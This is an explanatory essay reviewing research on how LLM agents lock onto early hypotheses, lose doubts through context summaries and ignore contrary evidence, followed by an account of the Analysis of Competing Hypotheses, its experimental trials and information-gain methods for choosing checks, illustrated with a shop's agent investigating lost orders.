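Kumaran and colleagues also found that GPT-4o and o1-preview kept visible answers more often than hidden ones, but all of these models are now old. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, 2026) found that presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it improved the match between confidence and accuracy by up to 26 per cent. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2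 on 150 questions and found that building on earlier answers affected each model's confidence differently. A developer therefore cannot assume that a new model has this bias as strongly as Gemma does.

### Searches follow the leading hypothesis

A visible answer can also influence what the agent looks at next. *The Context Gathering Decision Process* (Kausik, Swaminathan and Kallus, 2026) models an agent's search as a loop in which the agent implicitly picks a hypothesis and then gathers information with that hypothesis in mind. The paper assumes this behavior and does not measure it.

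They compare the process to Thompson sampling, a method that acts on each hypothesis in proportion to its probability. If the shop's agent did this and the probabilities stayed at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, about four in ten of its searches would concern the disk or the payment partner. The chance of ten searches in a row about the release would be 0.6 to the power of 10, or less than 1 per cent. The risk of lock-in comes from always acting on the current favourite instead of returning to the rivals in this way.

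*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of behaviour in a simple delegation task. In each of 50 rounds, an agent had to give an arithmetic question to one of two partners. Partner A was right 60 per cent of the time and partner B 50 per cent, but the agent did not know this. Before each choice, it could see how often it had used each partner and how well each had done. The researchers ran the task 30 times each with Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5.

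A standard exploration algorithm chose partner A in most rounds while still trying partner B. The language models tended to settle on one partner within the first few rounds and stay there, so their runs clustered at two extremes, where they chose A almost every time or almost never. In many runs they settled on the worse partner.

Some wrong choices are unavoidable in this task. Even if an agent gave each partner 25 questions, the worse one would have the better record by chance in about one run in five. The mistake was to stop comparing so early. Suppose A gets its first question wrong and B gets its first one right. An agent that always follows the better record will give B every later question. B's success rate will fall to about 50 per cent, but A's will stay at zero because the agent never tries A again. Even if the agent reads every figure correctly, it will never see a reason to switch.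 Choi and colleagues prove that in some cases this strategy's expected losses keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

The agent could see a complete tally, so forgetting cannot explain the result. The shop's agent could get stuck in a similar way if it never opened the disk's error log, since the evidence for a failing disk would stay as weak as it was in the first hour. But this comparison is an inference. Choosing a partner is a different task from explaining a fault, and the shop's agent can easily check the disk, whereas a question given to A could not also go to B.

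### What the summary leaves out

Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, three widely used coding agents, summarise their history by default, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026). The developer's instructions partly determine what the summary keeps. *RECAP* (2026), a study that trains agents to work with summaries, instructs the model to record its progress, key decisions, important observations, remaining steps and any critical data. The list does not include doubts, rival explanations or evidence against a decision.

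*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) collects 29 similar instructions from widely used agent systems, 21 of which ask for the decisions made or for the next steps. The shop's agent could follow such an instruction by writing "Decision: the release caused the losses. Next step: finish the repair," without mentioning the disk. A later session then could not tell whether the agent had tested the disk.

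None of this measures how often doubts disappear, and the nearest measurement is of lost instructions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that in real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what not to do, six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The agent can usually reread its code on disk, but it cannot recover a rule that existed only in the conversation. A doubt about a hypothesis also exists only in the conversation unless the agent has written it to a file, so doubts may be just as vulnerable.

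In the same study, however, no other method of shortening the history consistently did better than the default summaries, even when the agent could read the full earlier text from a file. Either the tasks seldom depended on what the summaries had lost, or the agents made little use of the file. An investigation may depend on discarded observations more than a programming task does, because an early detail sometimes becomes important only after a new hypothesis appears.

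### Later sessions act on the summary

Summaries may do harm through what they add as well as what they leave out. In the experiments in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), agents could look up earlier observations again, and deleting the oldest history was competitive with summarising it when the space for history was moderate. If lost information were the only problem with summaries, deletion should have been much worse.

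Min and Chen studied these additions with GPT-5.6 Luna, part of a model family OpenAI released in July 2026. Their agents did each of 90 tasks in simulated apps three times. The researchers split the agents' summaries into 26,881 entries and used a second model to judge whether each entry had a source in the results the agent had seen or in the previous summary. Only 3.4 per cent of recorded names and values lacked a source, compared with 21.0 per cent of decisions and 67.7 per cent of open tasks. These percentages are upper limits because the second model tended to miss sources.

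An open task without a source isn't necessarily a mistake, since plans usually come from the agent rather than its environment. Min and Chen therefore traced the failures back to their causes, excluding nine runs with a faulty task. In 29 of the remaining 35, the action that caused the failure followed an entry in the summary. Of these 29 entries, 22 had no support in the earlier results and three contradicted them. In one task, the user wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had requested. The summary reduced this to sending "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title it had found.

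The figure of 29 in 35 has the same weakness as Rossmo and Pollock's study of failed investigations, because successful agents presumably follow their summaries too. A better test is to remove the unsupported entries. When Min and Chen did this automatically, the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts rose by 2.1 to 8.9 per cent across two sets of tasks and two models, so the entries were doing some harm.

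These results only partly support the idea that guesses harden from one summary to the next. Only about a fifth of the unsupported decisions and tasks reappeared in the next summary, and about a twentieth were still there three summaries later. Instead, the model added about four new ones per summary. But an open task should disappear once the agent has done it, whereas a hypothesis such as "the release caused the losses" could stay for the whole investigation. Min and Chen's measure can also miss unsupported hypotheses that persist, because it counts the previous summary as a source. An unsupported guess can therefore become "supported" as soon as the model copies it into the next summary.

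*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models, describes a false belief that lasted. An agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro was playing the video game Pokémon Blue, in which the player has to give a thirsty guard a drink from a vending machine to get past him. In later remakes, the guard wants tea instead. The agent concluded several times that it needed the tea and spent many hours looking for it, though the item does not exist in Pokémon Blue. The mistaken idea came from what the model had learned in training about other versions of the game.

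The agent summarised its actions every 100 turns, condensed the summaries every 1,000 turns and kept a separate list of goals. Google's researchers call it "context poisoning" when false information gets into many of these records at once, and they report that it can take a very long time to undo. A second copy of the model read the same material every 25 turns and criticised the agent's play, but it sometimes contributed to the agent's fixations.

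The agent did sometimes change its approach. When it became trapped on a road in the same game, it tried one method after another for four hours until it thought of flying away. It may have been more flexible there because each failed escape was obvious at once, whereas failing to find tea in one building hardly lowers the chance of finding it in the next. The shop's agent is doing a search like the one for tea when it looks for a bug in the release. Each clean file makes the release hypothesis only slightly less likely, so the agent can check hundreds of files without clearly refuting it.

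The account of the game describes a few incidents without counting them, and it does not compare the agent with one that kept different notes. It shows that a false belief can survive repeated summarising, but not how often this happens.

### Evidence from 25,000 scientific runs

The experiments so far isolate single steps. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examines whole investigations, with more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. Four involve mostly routine work: simulating molecules, building models of surfaces, training programs to predict the properties of materials, and operating an atomic force microscope. In three others, the agent has to discover something hidden, namely the structure of a molecule, the metal ions in a solution or the layout of an electrical circuit. The eighth, planning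 how to synthesise a chemical, falls in between.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each with two scaffolds. In one, called ReAct, the agent writes out its reasoning along with its actions. In the other, it issues its actions in a fixed format that a program can read.

Ríos-García and colleagues studied how the agents reasoned by analysing 626 traces from the ReAct scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments or commitments. It then added links between them, for example to show that a piece of evidence contradicted a hypothesis or that one hypothesis had replaced another. The researchers defined good and bad reasoning as patterns of steps and links, and counted the traces that contained each pattern.

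In 68 per cent of traces, the agent ignored evidence at least once. In 53 per cent, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. It never updated a belief in 71 per cent of traces, and it revised a belief in response to contrary evidence in 26 per cent. The models differed considerably:

| Share of traces in which the agent... | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ignored some evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
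| left a hypothesis untested | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| never updated a belief | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| revised a belief after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

The text accompanying these figures in the study gives much lower revision rates, 4 per cent for Claude and 1 per cent for GPT-4o. The two models rank in the same order, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

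In one trace, a clear case of lock-in, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule and suspected an isopropyl ester. It simulated the ester's spectrum and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed three. The agent wrote that this ruled out the ester. Two messages later, it blamed the mismatch on errors in the simulation and submitted the ester as its answer. Like the shop's agent when it dismissed the timestamps, it rejected the evidence without checking whether its source was faulty.

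The overall percentages are harder to interpret. The 26 per cent is a share of all traces, including those in which the agent never met contrary evidence, so it does not mean that agents ignored three out of four refutations. An agent whose first hypothesis was right may also have had no reason to update it. The 71 and 26 per cent figures are largely the same finding counted in two ways. They add up to almost 100, both overall and for each model, because nearly every trace with any revision had one that followed contrary evidence.

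Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed a hypothesis after contrary evidence in 41 per cent of its traces and left a contradiction unresolved in 23 per cent, though some traces may contain both. N. M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the researchers, was therefore too sweeping when he told Science News, for *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, that even with clear evidence against a line of investigation, the AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan".

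The figure for ignored evidence probably also includes much harmless behaviour. The labelling rules count every tool result as evidence, even a list of files, and treat it as ignored if no later step is linked to it. But an agent that saves a file and receives a confirmation usually has nothing to revise. This may be why the rate was highest in routine work, at 82 per cent, and lowest in the domains where agents had to form and test hypotheses, at 60 per cent.

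Using a model to label the traces also adds uncertainty. The researchers told Claude to omit any link it was unsure about, and it read the traces in stretches of 20 messages, so it could miss cases where the agent used evidence much later. Each missed link makes an agent look less responsive than it was. In one of the researchers' examples of ignored evidence, the agent receives a list of 20 possible molecules. It then writes that it is looking back at the list and will focus on the molecules with a certain chemical group, so it made at least some use of the evidence.

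Three experts reviewed the labels in 25 traces and agreed with 95.7 per cent of Claude's labels, slightly more often than they agreed with one another. But they accepted nearly all the labels, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.067 among the experts. The researchers argue that kappa is misleading when almost every verdict is the same, and they prefer an adjusted version, which was 0.853. Whichever measure is used, the experts' acceptance of the links Claude drew is weaker evidence about the links it missed.

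### How much depends on the model

Ríos-García and colleagues also asked what determined whether an agent completed its task. They estimated each language model's abilities from separate questions about the facts and the reasoning in each domain, then built a statistical model to predict the agents' success. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the variation that the statistical model explained, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1 per cent, and the choice of scaffold for only 1.5 per cent.

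The result is too narrow to support the paper's conclusion that better scaffolds alone cannot repair the agents' reasoning. It concerns task success, not belief revision, and the two scaffolds differ mainly in how the agent expresses its actions. Neither makes the agent keep a list of rival hypotheses or get a second opinion. Comparing them can show that the difference between them matters little, but a very different scaffold might still have a large effect.

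In another experiment, the researchers had agents continue an earlier run from partway through, with its actions, results and reasoning up to that point in their history. In routine domains, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to improve the success rate, and steps from a failed run made little difference. In synthesis planning and in identifying molecules and ions, a successful start helped only when it covered nearly the whole run, which left the agent little to work out.

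The experiment does not settle whether a bad first guess is the main obstacle in these harder domains. If it were, we might expect a good start to help more, but an agent may spend its first two steps collecting data, before it has any hypothesis. A more informative experiment would compare runs replayed until just after the earlier agent named a wrong hypothesis with runs replayed until just before.

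The study also provides little evidence about summaries. Each agent made only 20 to 40 calls to the model, and the scaffolds kept adding to a single history without summarising it. If the history grew too long, they cut earlier tool results to 100 characters but left the agent's own messages intact. After such a cut, an agent would keep its interpretations but lose most of the evidence behind them. The same arrangement led one of Fryer and colleagues' two reasoners to the wrong conclusion.

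### Results on newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, so neither represents the agents of late 2026. Science News noted that agents built on reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, had not yet been tested on these tasks. GPT-OSS-120B reasons this way, but it made formatting errors in 41 per cent of its traces, so its results are a poor guide to what reasoning models can do.

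Results from the second half of 2026 cover parts of this process. Min and Chen's experiments show that agents using GPT-5.6 Luna can fail by acting on unsupported entries in their summaries. On the same kind of task, these agents succeeded 84.1 per cent of the time with their full history and 76.8 per cent with ordinary summaries, so the problem persists in a recent model. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that modern reasoning models compute exact posteriors when the problem supplies the necessary inputs, but an agent investigating lost orders has to choose the likelihoods itself.

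An agent also has to notice that an update is due. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) examined an agent that planned its own research. The agent regularly moved from hypotheses to tests, and often from tests to evidence, but then went on to the next hypothesis or test without ever explicitly stating a belief and updating it based on what it had found. It may have changed its mind without writing this down, but an agent that later resumed the work from its notes would not know.

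## Recording rival hypotheses and choosing evidence that separates them

A later session can't revise beliefs that an agent never stated. Intelligence agencies have a similar problem with human analysts, and their best-known remedy is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a procedure for writing down rival explanations and rating each piece of evidence against all of them. CIA veteran Richards Heuer described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). According to *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), a 2004 US law made structured techniques like this compulsory in intelligence work, after the September 11 attacks and the invasion of Iraq exposed serious failures.

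Heuer wanted to break analysts' common habit of picking the answer that seems most likely, checking whether the available information supports it, and looking no further if it does.

### Heuer's eight steps

Step 1 of the procedure in Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* is to list the hypotheses. People with different backgrounds suggest every explanation they can think of before anyone judges the suggestions. When they shorten the list, they should drop only hypotheses that some evidence contradicts. A hypothesis that lacks support stays, because nobody will look for evidence about an explanation they have discarded. The shop's agent lists the release, the disk and the payment partner as its hypotheses.

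Step 2 is to list the evidence, including assumptions and any evidence that is missing. For each hypothesis, the analyst asks what they should see if it were true. For example, a failing disk usually leaves errors in its own log. The agent checks that log and finds none.

Missing evidence counts against a hypothesis only if the evidence would probably have been visible were the hypothesis true. Heuer gives the example of India's 1998 nuclear tests. US intelligence had reported no indication of a test in the near term, but if India was hiding its preparations, analysts should have expected to see little whether or not a test was coming. Likewise, the clean disk log isn't evidence against a disk fault if the disk doesn't record its errors.

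In step 3, the analyst puts the hypotheses and the evidence into a matrix. A plus means the evidence is consistent with the hypothesis, a minus means it is inconsistent, and a double minus means it is a strong argument against the hypothesis.

| Evidence | Release | Failing disk | Payment partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers report failed checkouts | + | + | + |
| Losses began before the release | − | + | + |
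| The disk's error log is clean | + | − | + |
| Orders paid by bank transfer also disappear | + | + | − − |

The agent fills in the matrix one row at a time, so it compares all the hypotheses on the same piece of evidence. The top row is not diagnostic, because all three hypotheses predict it equally well. The last row counts heavily against the payment partner hypothesis, because bank transfers never pass through the partner.

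In step 4, the agent removes the rows that don't separate the hypotheses and reconsiders how the hypotheses are worded. It might split "failing disk" into a damaged disk and a full one. It moves the customers' complaints to a separate list instead of deleting them, since a hypothesis added later might not predict them.

The agent then works down the columns and tries to disprove each hypothesis (step 5). The one with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely. The release and the disk have one each, and the payment partner has a double minus.

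In step 6, the agent tests how much the conclusion depends on a few items of evidence. If the order log's timestamps are wrong, the release hypothesis loses its only minus and becomes the leading hypothesis, so the agent should check the timestamps before anything else. Heuer advises returning to the original material at this step, so a long-running agent should reread the log itself rather than its own note about the log.

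The analyst next reports how likely all the hypotheses are, including the rejected ones (step 7), and names future observations that would change the conclusion (step 8). Heuer argues that naming these observations in advance makes them harder to explain away. If the shop's agent had written down its likelihood of 0.1 before opening the order log, anyone who read its notes could at least have seen that it later changed the figure to 0.4.

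### Why ACH ranks hypotheses by the evidence against them

Heuer counts only the minuses because anyone can compile a long list of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis. Such a list proves little, because rival hypotheses may predict the same things. A single inconsistent item, however, may be enough to reject a hypothesis.

If a finding is impossible under a hypothesis, its likelihood is zero, so Bayes' rule gives the hypothesis a posterior probability of zero, however much other evidence fits. But no finding can establish a hypothesis just by fitting it well.

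Few findings are that decisive. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from misusing the philosopher Karl Popper's ideas about refutation. Popper was writing about universal claims such as "all swans are white", which one black swan disproves. Analysts usually investigate particular events, and a report that contradicts their hypothesis may simply be wrong.

Except in extreme cases, evidence for one hypothesis is also evidence against its rivals. The early losses favour the disk over the release by 5 to 1, whether the agent records them as evidence for the disk or against the release. Ignoring supporting evidence can therefore discard information. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, hypothesis A has four pieces of strongly consistent evidence and one strongly inconsistent, scored 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2. Hypothesis B has scores of 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH prefers B because it counts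 only the negative scores, even though B's only support is a single score of 1.

The best defence of the rule is that it corrects a bias. People who overweight supporting evidence may do better by ignoring it than by weighing it themselves. Whether this defence holds depends on how biased the analyst is.

### Where counting goes wrong

Suppose the agent has ruled out the payment partner and considers the other two hypotheses equally probable. It then finds two weak pieces of evidence against the disk and one strong piece against the release:

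| Evidence | Likelihood if the disk is failing | Likelihood if the release is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| The disk is fairly new | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Other programs on the same disk work normally | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Orders also disappear on a server that never received the release | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Product | 0.128 | 0.0072 |

The disk hypothesis has two minuses and the release hypothesis has one, so counting minuses favours the release, but multiplying the likelihoods favours the disk by 0.128 to 0.0072, or about 18 to 1. Giving the strong item a double minus would still leave the two hypotheses tied at two minuses each. The strong item favours the disk by 40 to 1, while each weak item favours the release by only 1.5 to 1, so about nine weak items would be needed to balance the strong one.

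Heuer calls the count "only a rough ranking" and tells analysts to reconsider the weight of each item afterwards. He also suggests an optional refinement that solves most of the problem. The analyst writes in each cell the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. These probabilities are likelihoods, and an agent can multiply them as easily as it can count minuses. The agent also needs the priors, which ACH leaves out.

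Numbers also reduce the ambiguity of the symbols. Mandel and colleagues describe three analysts who agree that five items count mildly against A and three count more heavily against B. They differ only in how strong an item must be to earn a −2. The first gives all three of B's items a −2 and ranks A first, the second gives two of them a −2 and has a tie, and the third gives none a −2 and ranks B first.

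Multiplying likelihoods does not help when two reports share a source. Suppose a dashboard and a weekly summary both show that the losses began before the release, but both take their dates from the order log. If the agent treats them as separate, the likelihood ratio becomes 5 × 5 = 25 in favour of the disk over the release, when the evidence supports only 5. The correct calculation for two pieces of evidence is:

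P(E1 and E2 | H) = P(E1 | H) × P(E2 | H and E1)

Once the agent has seen the dashboard, it should expect the summary to agree whichever hypothesis is true. The last factor is then close to 1 under every hypothesis, so the summary adds almost no evidence. An agent can avoid counting the same evidence twice by recording the original source of each item and putting reports that share a source in a single row.

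### Trials of ACH

An early experiment, reported in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004; later republished as Lehner and colleagues, 2008), found a benefit for some people. The 24 participants were employees of a research corporation, and half had worked as intelligence analysts. The participants investigated the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa and considered three possible causes: a crew member had rammed the gunpowder in too hard, static electricity had ignited it, or the gun captain had planted a device.

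Participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the causes after each round. Half used ACH and rated each item against every cause as they read, while the others gave their ratings at the end. The researchers measured how strongly people's confidence in a cause predicted their ratings of the next round's evidence. A correlation near zero would mean that prior belief had little influence on the ratings.

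Among people without experience as analysts, the correlation was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Experienced analysts showed less bias without ACH, and using it did not reduce that bias. Their correlations were 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. ACH also did not make people significantly more willing to move away from their first choice.

These subgroups contained only five to seven people. The statistical test treated each person's nine correlations as separate observations, so the 45 observations for inexperienced people without ACH came from five participants. The benefit for beginners is therefore less certain than the test suggests. The form the bias took may be a more dependable result. People reversed the direction of diagnostic evidence in only 14 of 984 ratings, but often gave evidence less weight when it supported a cause they thought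 unlikely. Recording evidence only as a plus or minus would miss most of that distortion.

The UK Cabinet Office has taught the country's intelligence community a version of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). When participants in a later experiment used it on a case adapted from the pre-war intelligence about Iraqi weapons, it did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. The experiment had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so its result is only weak evidence that the method does nothing.

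Those trials measured bias, whereas Mandel and colleagues measured accuracy, using a problem with a correct answer. They randomly assigned 50 UK intelligence analysts, who had 14 months of experience on average, either to train in ACH and use it or to work however they liked. The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man came from. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent) and how common 12 characteristics were in each, such as speaking a certain language. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives posterior probabilities of 8, 15, 46 and 31 per cent.

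The ACH group's probabilities were wrong by 0.26 on average and the other group's by 0.21, a difference that could be due to chance. Random numbers would have been wrong by 0.33. The four probabilities should have added up to 1, but their sum averaged 1.77 with ACH and 1.54 without. Totals above 1 are a known effect of judging the parts of a question separately.

ACH did help analysts judge which evidence was useful. In the ACH group, the analysts' ratings of how useful each characteristic was had a correlation of 0.68 with how much it actually improved the chance of choosing the right tribe, compared with 0.17 in the other group. But the analysts who rated the evidence well with ACH did not give noticeably more accurate probabilities.

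The analysts' notes from the same experiment suggest why. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) studied those notes in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, so their results do not come from an independent trial. Only 5 of the 25 people in the ACH group ranked the tribes by inconsistent evidence alone, as their training required, and most added up the evidence on both sides. Only 3 used the tribes' shares of the population, compared with 13 of the 25 in the other group. In 9 cases the final conclusion did not match the analyst's own matrix. Nine of the 25 people in the ACH group picked the right tribe, compared with 8 of the 24 in the other group who gave an answer. Guessing would have produced about 6 in each group.

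Mandel and colleagues also tested two corrections that need no training. They first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 1, so that 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, for instance, became 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25. This reduced the average error from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 0.09, a total improvement of 61 per cent. Averaging the answers of groups of three produced much of the gain.

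Some of that improvement arose because the correct probabilities were all moderate, so any method that pulls extreme answers towards the middle will reduce the error. Averaging random numbers reduced it by a similar amount. But averaging the analysts' answers also brought the order of the tribes closer to the correct one, which averaging random numbers did not.

Every trial described so far gave people a complete list of hypotheses. Mandel and colleagues see no reason why ACH should work better on messier problems, but their task could not test whether it helps people think of explanations they would otherwise miss. Participants also could not choose what to investigate. In another trial, 191 law students chose what to ask about a suspect. Students trained in ACH and students who had only read about cognitive bias both preferred questions that could clear the suspect, and their estimates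 of his guilt did not differ. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix.

The bias that ACH is meant to correct may also be less common among analysts than Heuer thought. In a test of 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets, 66 per cent weighed the evidence on both sides, 19 per cent relied on supporting evidence and 15 per cent on contrary evidence. When the credibility of the evidence changed, nearly all of those who weighed both sides changed their answer appropriately. Only a third of those who relied on contrary evidence did, although that group had just nine people.

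Even the orientation of the matrix may matter. In an experiment with 161 students and staff at a UK university, people were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence when the hypotheses were in rows and the evidence in columns, the reverse of Heuer's layout.

*Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) covers six experiments and concludes that ACH as a whole has little or no benefit for judgment and may harm it, though parts of it might help. That is a fair reading of the results, but most of the experiments were small.

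### What a written matrix can do for an agent

The matrix seems to help people notice which evidence separates the hypotheses. In the tribe experiment, 15 of the 25 analysts using ACH checked how far their conclusion depended on particular assumptions, compared with one of the analysts who did not use it. The matrix does not ensure that people combine the evidence correctly, and counting minuses makes them worse at this.

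An agent can record its hypotheses, priors, likelihoods and sources in a table, and a short program can multiply the priors by the likelihoods and scale the results to add up to 1. A later session can then check the entries. For example, it can see that the early start was given a likelihood of 0.4, when that was entered and why, all of which would be missing from a note like "release, probably".

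The agent still chooses the likelihoods in the table, so its bias can affect them. A column for the strongest argument against the leading hypothesis might help, since O'Brien's students became less biased when she asked them why their suspect might be innocent. Software can require an agent to complete the table, but it cannot easily check whether the entries are honest estimates.

### Structured techniques in language models

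None of these trials involved language models, which can process a large matrix without the memory limits that ACH was partly designed to overcome. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, tested whether techniques of this kind help models propose hypotheses. Their benchmark, HypoArena, has 988 cases from six fields. The researchers made the cases by removing the conclusions from finished documents, such as scientific papers and reports on accidents or computer failures. A model reads what remains and proposes one or more hypotheses with reasons for them. Another model then compares the proposals of two competitors, whose identities are hidden. Each competitor's rating starts at 1,500 and is adjusted using the results of many such comparisons.

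Each of 15 models answered the cases directly in one condition. In the other, it could choose from 12 intelligence analysis techniques and apply several in sequence. The techniques included ACH and the "premortem", in which the model assumes its leading hypothesis is wrong and works out how that could have happened. The study gives no separate result for ACH, so it does not show whether ACH helped.

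The techniques helped some models and hurt others. Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, gained 88 points, and its share of wins rose from 12 to 21 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest, lost nearly 60 points, and its share fell from 72 to 57 per cent. Across all 15 models, a model's original strength barely predicted whether it would benefit.

The effect of the techniques varied by field, which the overall averages don't show. In finance, computer operations and accident investigation, where a model could submit several hypotheses, the techniques raised the average rating of 11 of the 15 models. In the three scientific fields, where a model submitted only one, they lowered it for 12 of the 15. Claude Opus 4.6's rating fell in both groups, by an average of about 15 points in the first three fields and about 100 in the scientific ones.

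A possible reason is what Zhong and colleagues call candidate compression. In some traces, a model identified several plausible explanations while using the techniques but left most of them out of its final answer. Having to submit a single hypothesis would force it to drop the others. But the scientific cases differ from the rest in many ways, and techniques designed for investigations may simply suit them less well.

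Two judging models disagreed on about a third of individual comparisons but ranked the 15 models similarly. In three fields, human experts' overall ranking nearly matched the main judge's. The larger limitation for studying lock-in is that HypoArena rates how good a set of hypotheses looks before anyone knows the answer. No new evidence arrives, so the benchmark cannot show whether a model that lists more rivals will later abandon a wrong favourite. It does give a reason to save the whole list in the working notes, because a model may think of an explanation and still drop it when writing its conclusion.

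### Choosing the next check

A list of rivals is most useful if it influences what the agent examines next. Dhami and colleagues compared their analysts' rankings of the evidence with a measure called information gain, and an agent can use the same measure to choose between checks before doing any of them. It starts from entropy, a measure of how uncertain the agent is:

H = −(sum over the hypotheses of P(h) × log2 P(h))

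The unit is the bit. Two equally probable hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. The shop agent's original priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give 1.30 bits. The expected information gain of a check is the average amount by which its answer would reduce this figure:

expected gain = H now − (sum over the possible answers of P(answer) × H after that answer)

Suppose the agent considers asking whether the losses began before the release. From the likelihoods of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, the probability of a yes is 0.26. A yes would leave probabilities of 0.23, 0.58 and 0.19, with an entropy of 1.40 bits. A no would leave 0.73, 0.20 and 0.07, with an entropy of 1.06 bits. The expected gain is:

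1.30 − (0.26 × 1.40 + 0.74 × 1.06) = about 0.15 bits

A yes would leave the agent less certain than before, because it undermines the leading hypothesis without clearly establishing a replacement. The question is still worth asking because reading the log raises the agent's expected chance of naming the right cause from 0.60 to 0.69. An agent that judged each check by whether it felt more certain afterwards would learn to avoid such questions.

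Other checks compare as follows:

| Check | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Ask whether orders are still being lost | 0 bits |
| Read one of the release's 200 files | 0.002 bits |
| Ask whether the losses began before the release | 0.15 bits |
| Run a conclusive test of the disk | 0.88 bits |

All three hypotheses predict continuing losses equally strongly, so checking whether losses are continuing would not change their probabilities. The figure for reading a file assumes that, if the release is to blame, the fault is equally likely to be in any of the 200 files and the agent will recognise it. An agent absorbed in the release hypothesis would naturally read another file next, but it can expect to learn about 65 times as much from the order log.

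Dhami and colleagues found that people don't automatically look for observations that could prove them wrong. The analysts using ACH named 68 future observations to watch for, but only 19 would have counted against their conclusion.

### What the calculation leaves out

Expected gain doesn't account for the time and other resources a test uses. If the disk test takes an hour and the log query takes a minute, the log query yields about ten times as much information per minute, so the agent should run it first even though the disk test is more informative. The calculation also gives all errors equal weight. If a failing disk could destroy customers' records, the agent may have good reason to test it early even when the disk is an unlikely cause.

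Looking only one check ahead can also mislead the agent. Asking the payment partner for access to its records reveals nothing by itself about the lost orders, but the records might settle the question. The agent should therefore treat requesting and reading the records as a single check when estimating its value and the time and resources required.

The formula measures uncertainty only among the hypotheses the agent has listed, so its most serious omission is any explanation not on that list. Suppose the real cause is an unlisted one, such as a clean-up program that mistakenly deletes some orders on weekdays. The agent can run many well-chosen checks and become nearly certain of whichever listed hypothesis fits least badly.

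### Keeping an entry for an unknown cause

Heuer advises analysts to keep unproven hypotheses on the list until evidence disproves them. An agent can extend this advice to explanations nobody has thought of by adding an entry called "unknown cause". Experience is the best guide to its prior. If one in twenty of the shop's investigations found a cause that was not on the original list, 0.05 is reasonable. The other three priors then shrink to 0.57, 0.285 and 0.095.

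The entry for an unknown cause also needs likelihoods, even though such a cause makes no definite predictions. The agent can estimate how often it would see the finding across all sorts of causes, and use 0.5 for a yes-or-no question when it has no better estimate. The entry will then lose probability when the named hypotheses predict the findings well and gain it when they all predict them poorly.

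Including this entry for an unknown cause makes it slightly useful to ask whether orders are still being lost. Suppose continuing losses have a probability of 0.95 under each of the three named hypotheses and 0.5 under the unknown cause. The expected information gain from asking then rises from 0 to about 0.05 bits. If the agent asks on a Sunday and finds that the losses have stopped, the probability of an unknown cause rises from 0.05 to about 0.34, while the order of the other three stays the same.

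A workable rule is for the agent to look for new hypotheses whenever the probability it assigns to an unknown cause passes a preset threshold, such as 0.2, or whenever a reliable finding is improbable under every named hypothesis. The agent should first check that the finding is real, because a broken counter could also make losses seem to stop on a Sunday. Without that check, it would over-revise by looking for a new hypothesis after every odd measurement.

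When the agent thinks of the clean-up program as a possible cause, it should take that hypothesis's prior from the probability it had given to an unknown cause before the Sunday finding, then recalculate from the beginning. This keeps the total at 1 and avoids the inflated probabilities that Mandel and colleagues found when analysts judged four tribes separately. The agent also has to score the new hypothesis against all the earlier evidence, including items it had set aside because they did not separate the old hypotheses.

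The clean-up program hypothesis will fit the Sunday finding very well because the agent came up with it to explain that finding. Its prior should reflect how plausible it would have seemed before the finding, and the agent should look for a prediction it has not yet checked. If the program is to blame, orders should disappear when it runs. The "unknown cause" entry keeps the remaining probability, and the agent never deletes it.

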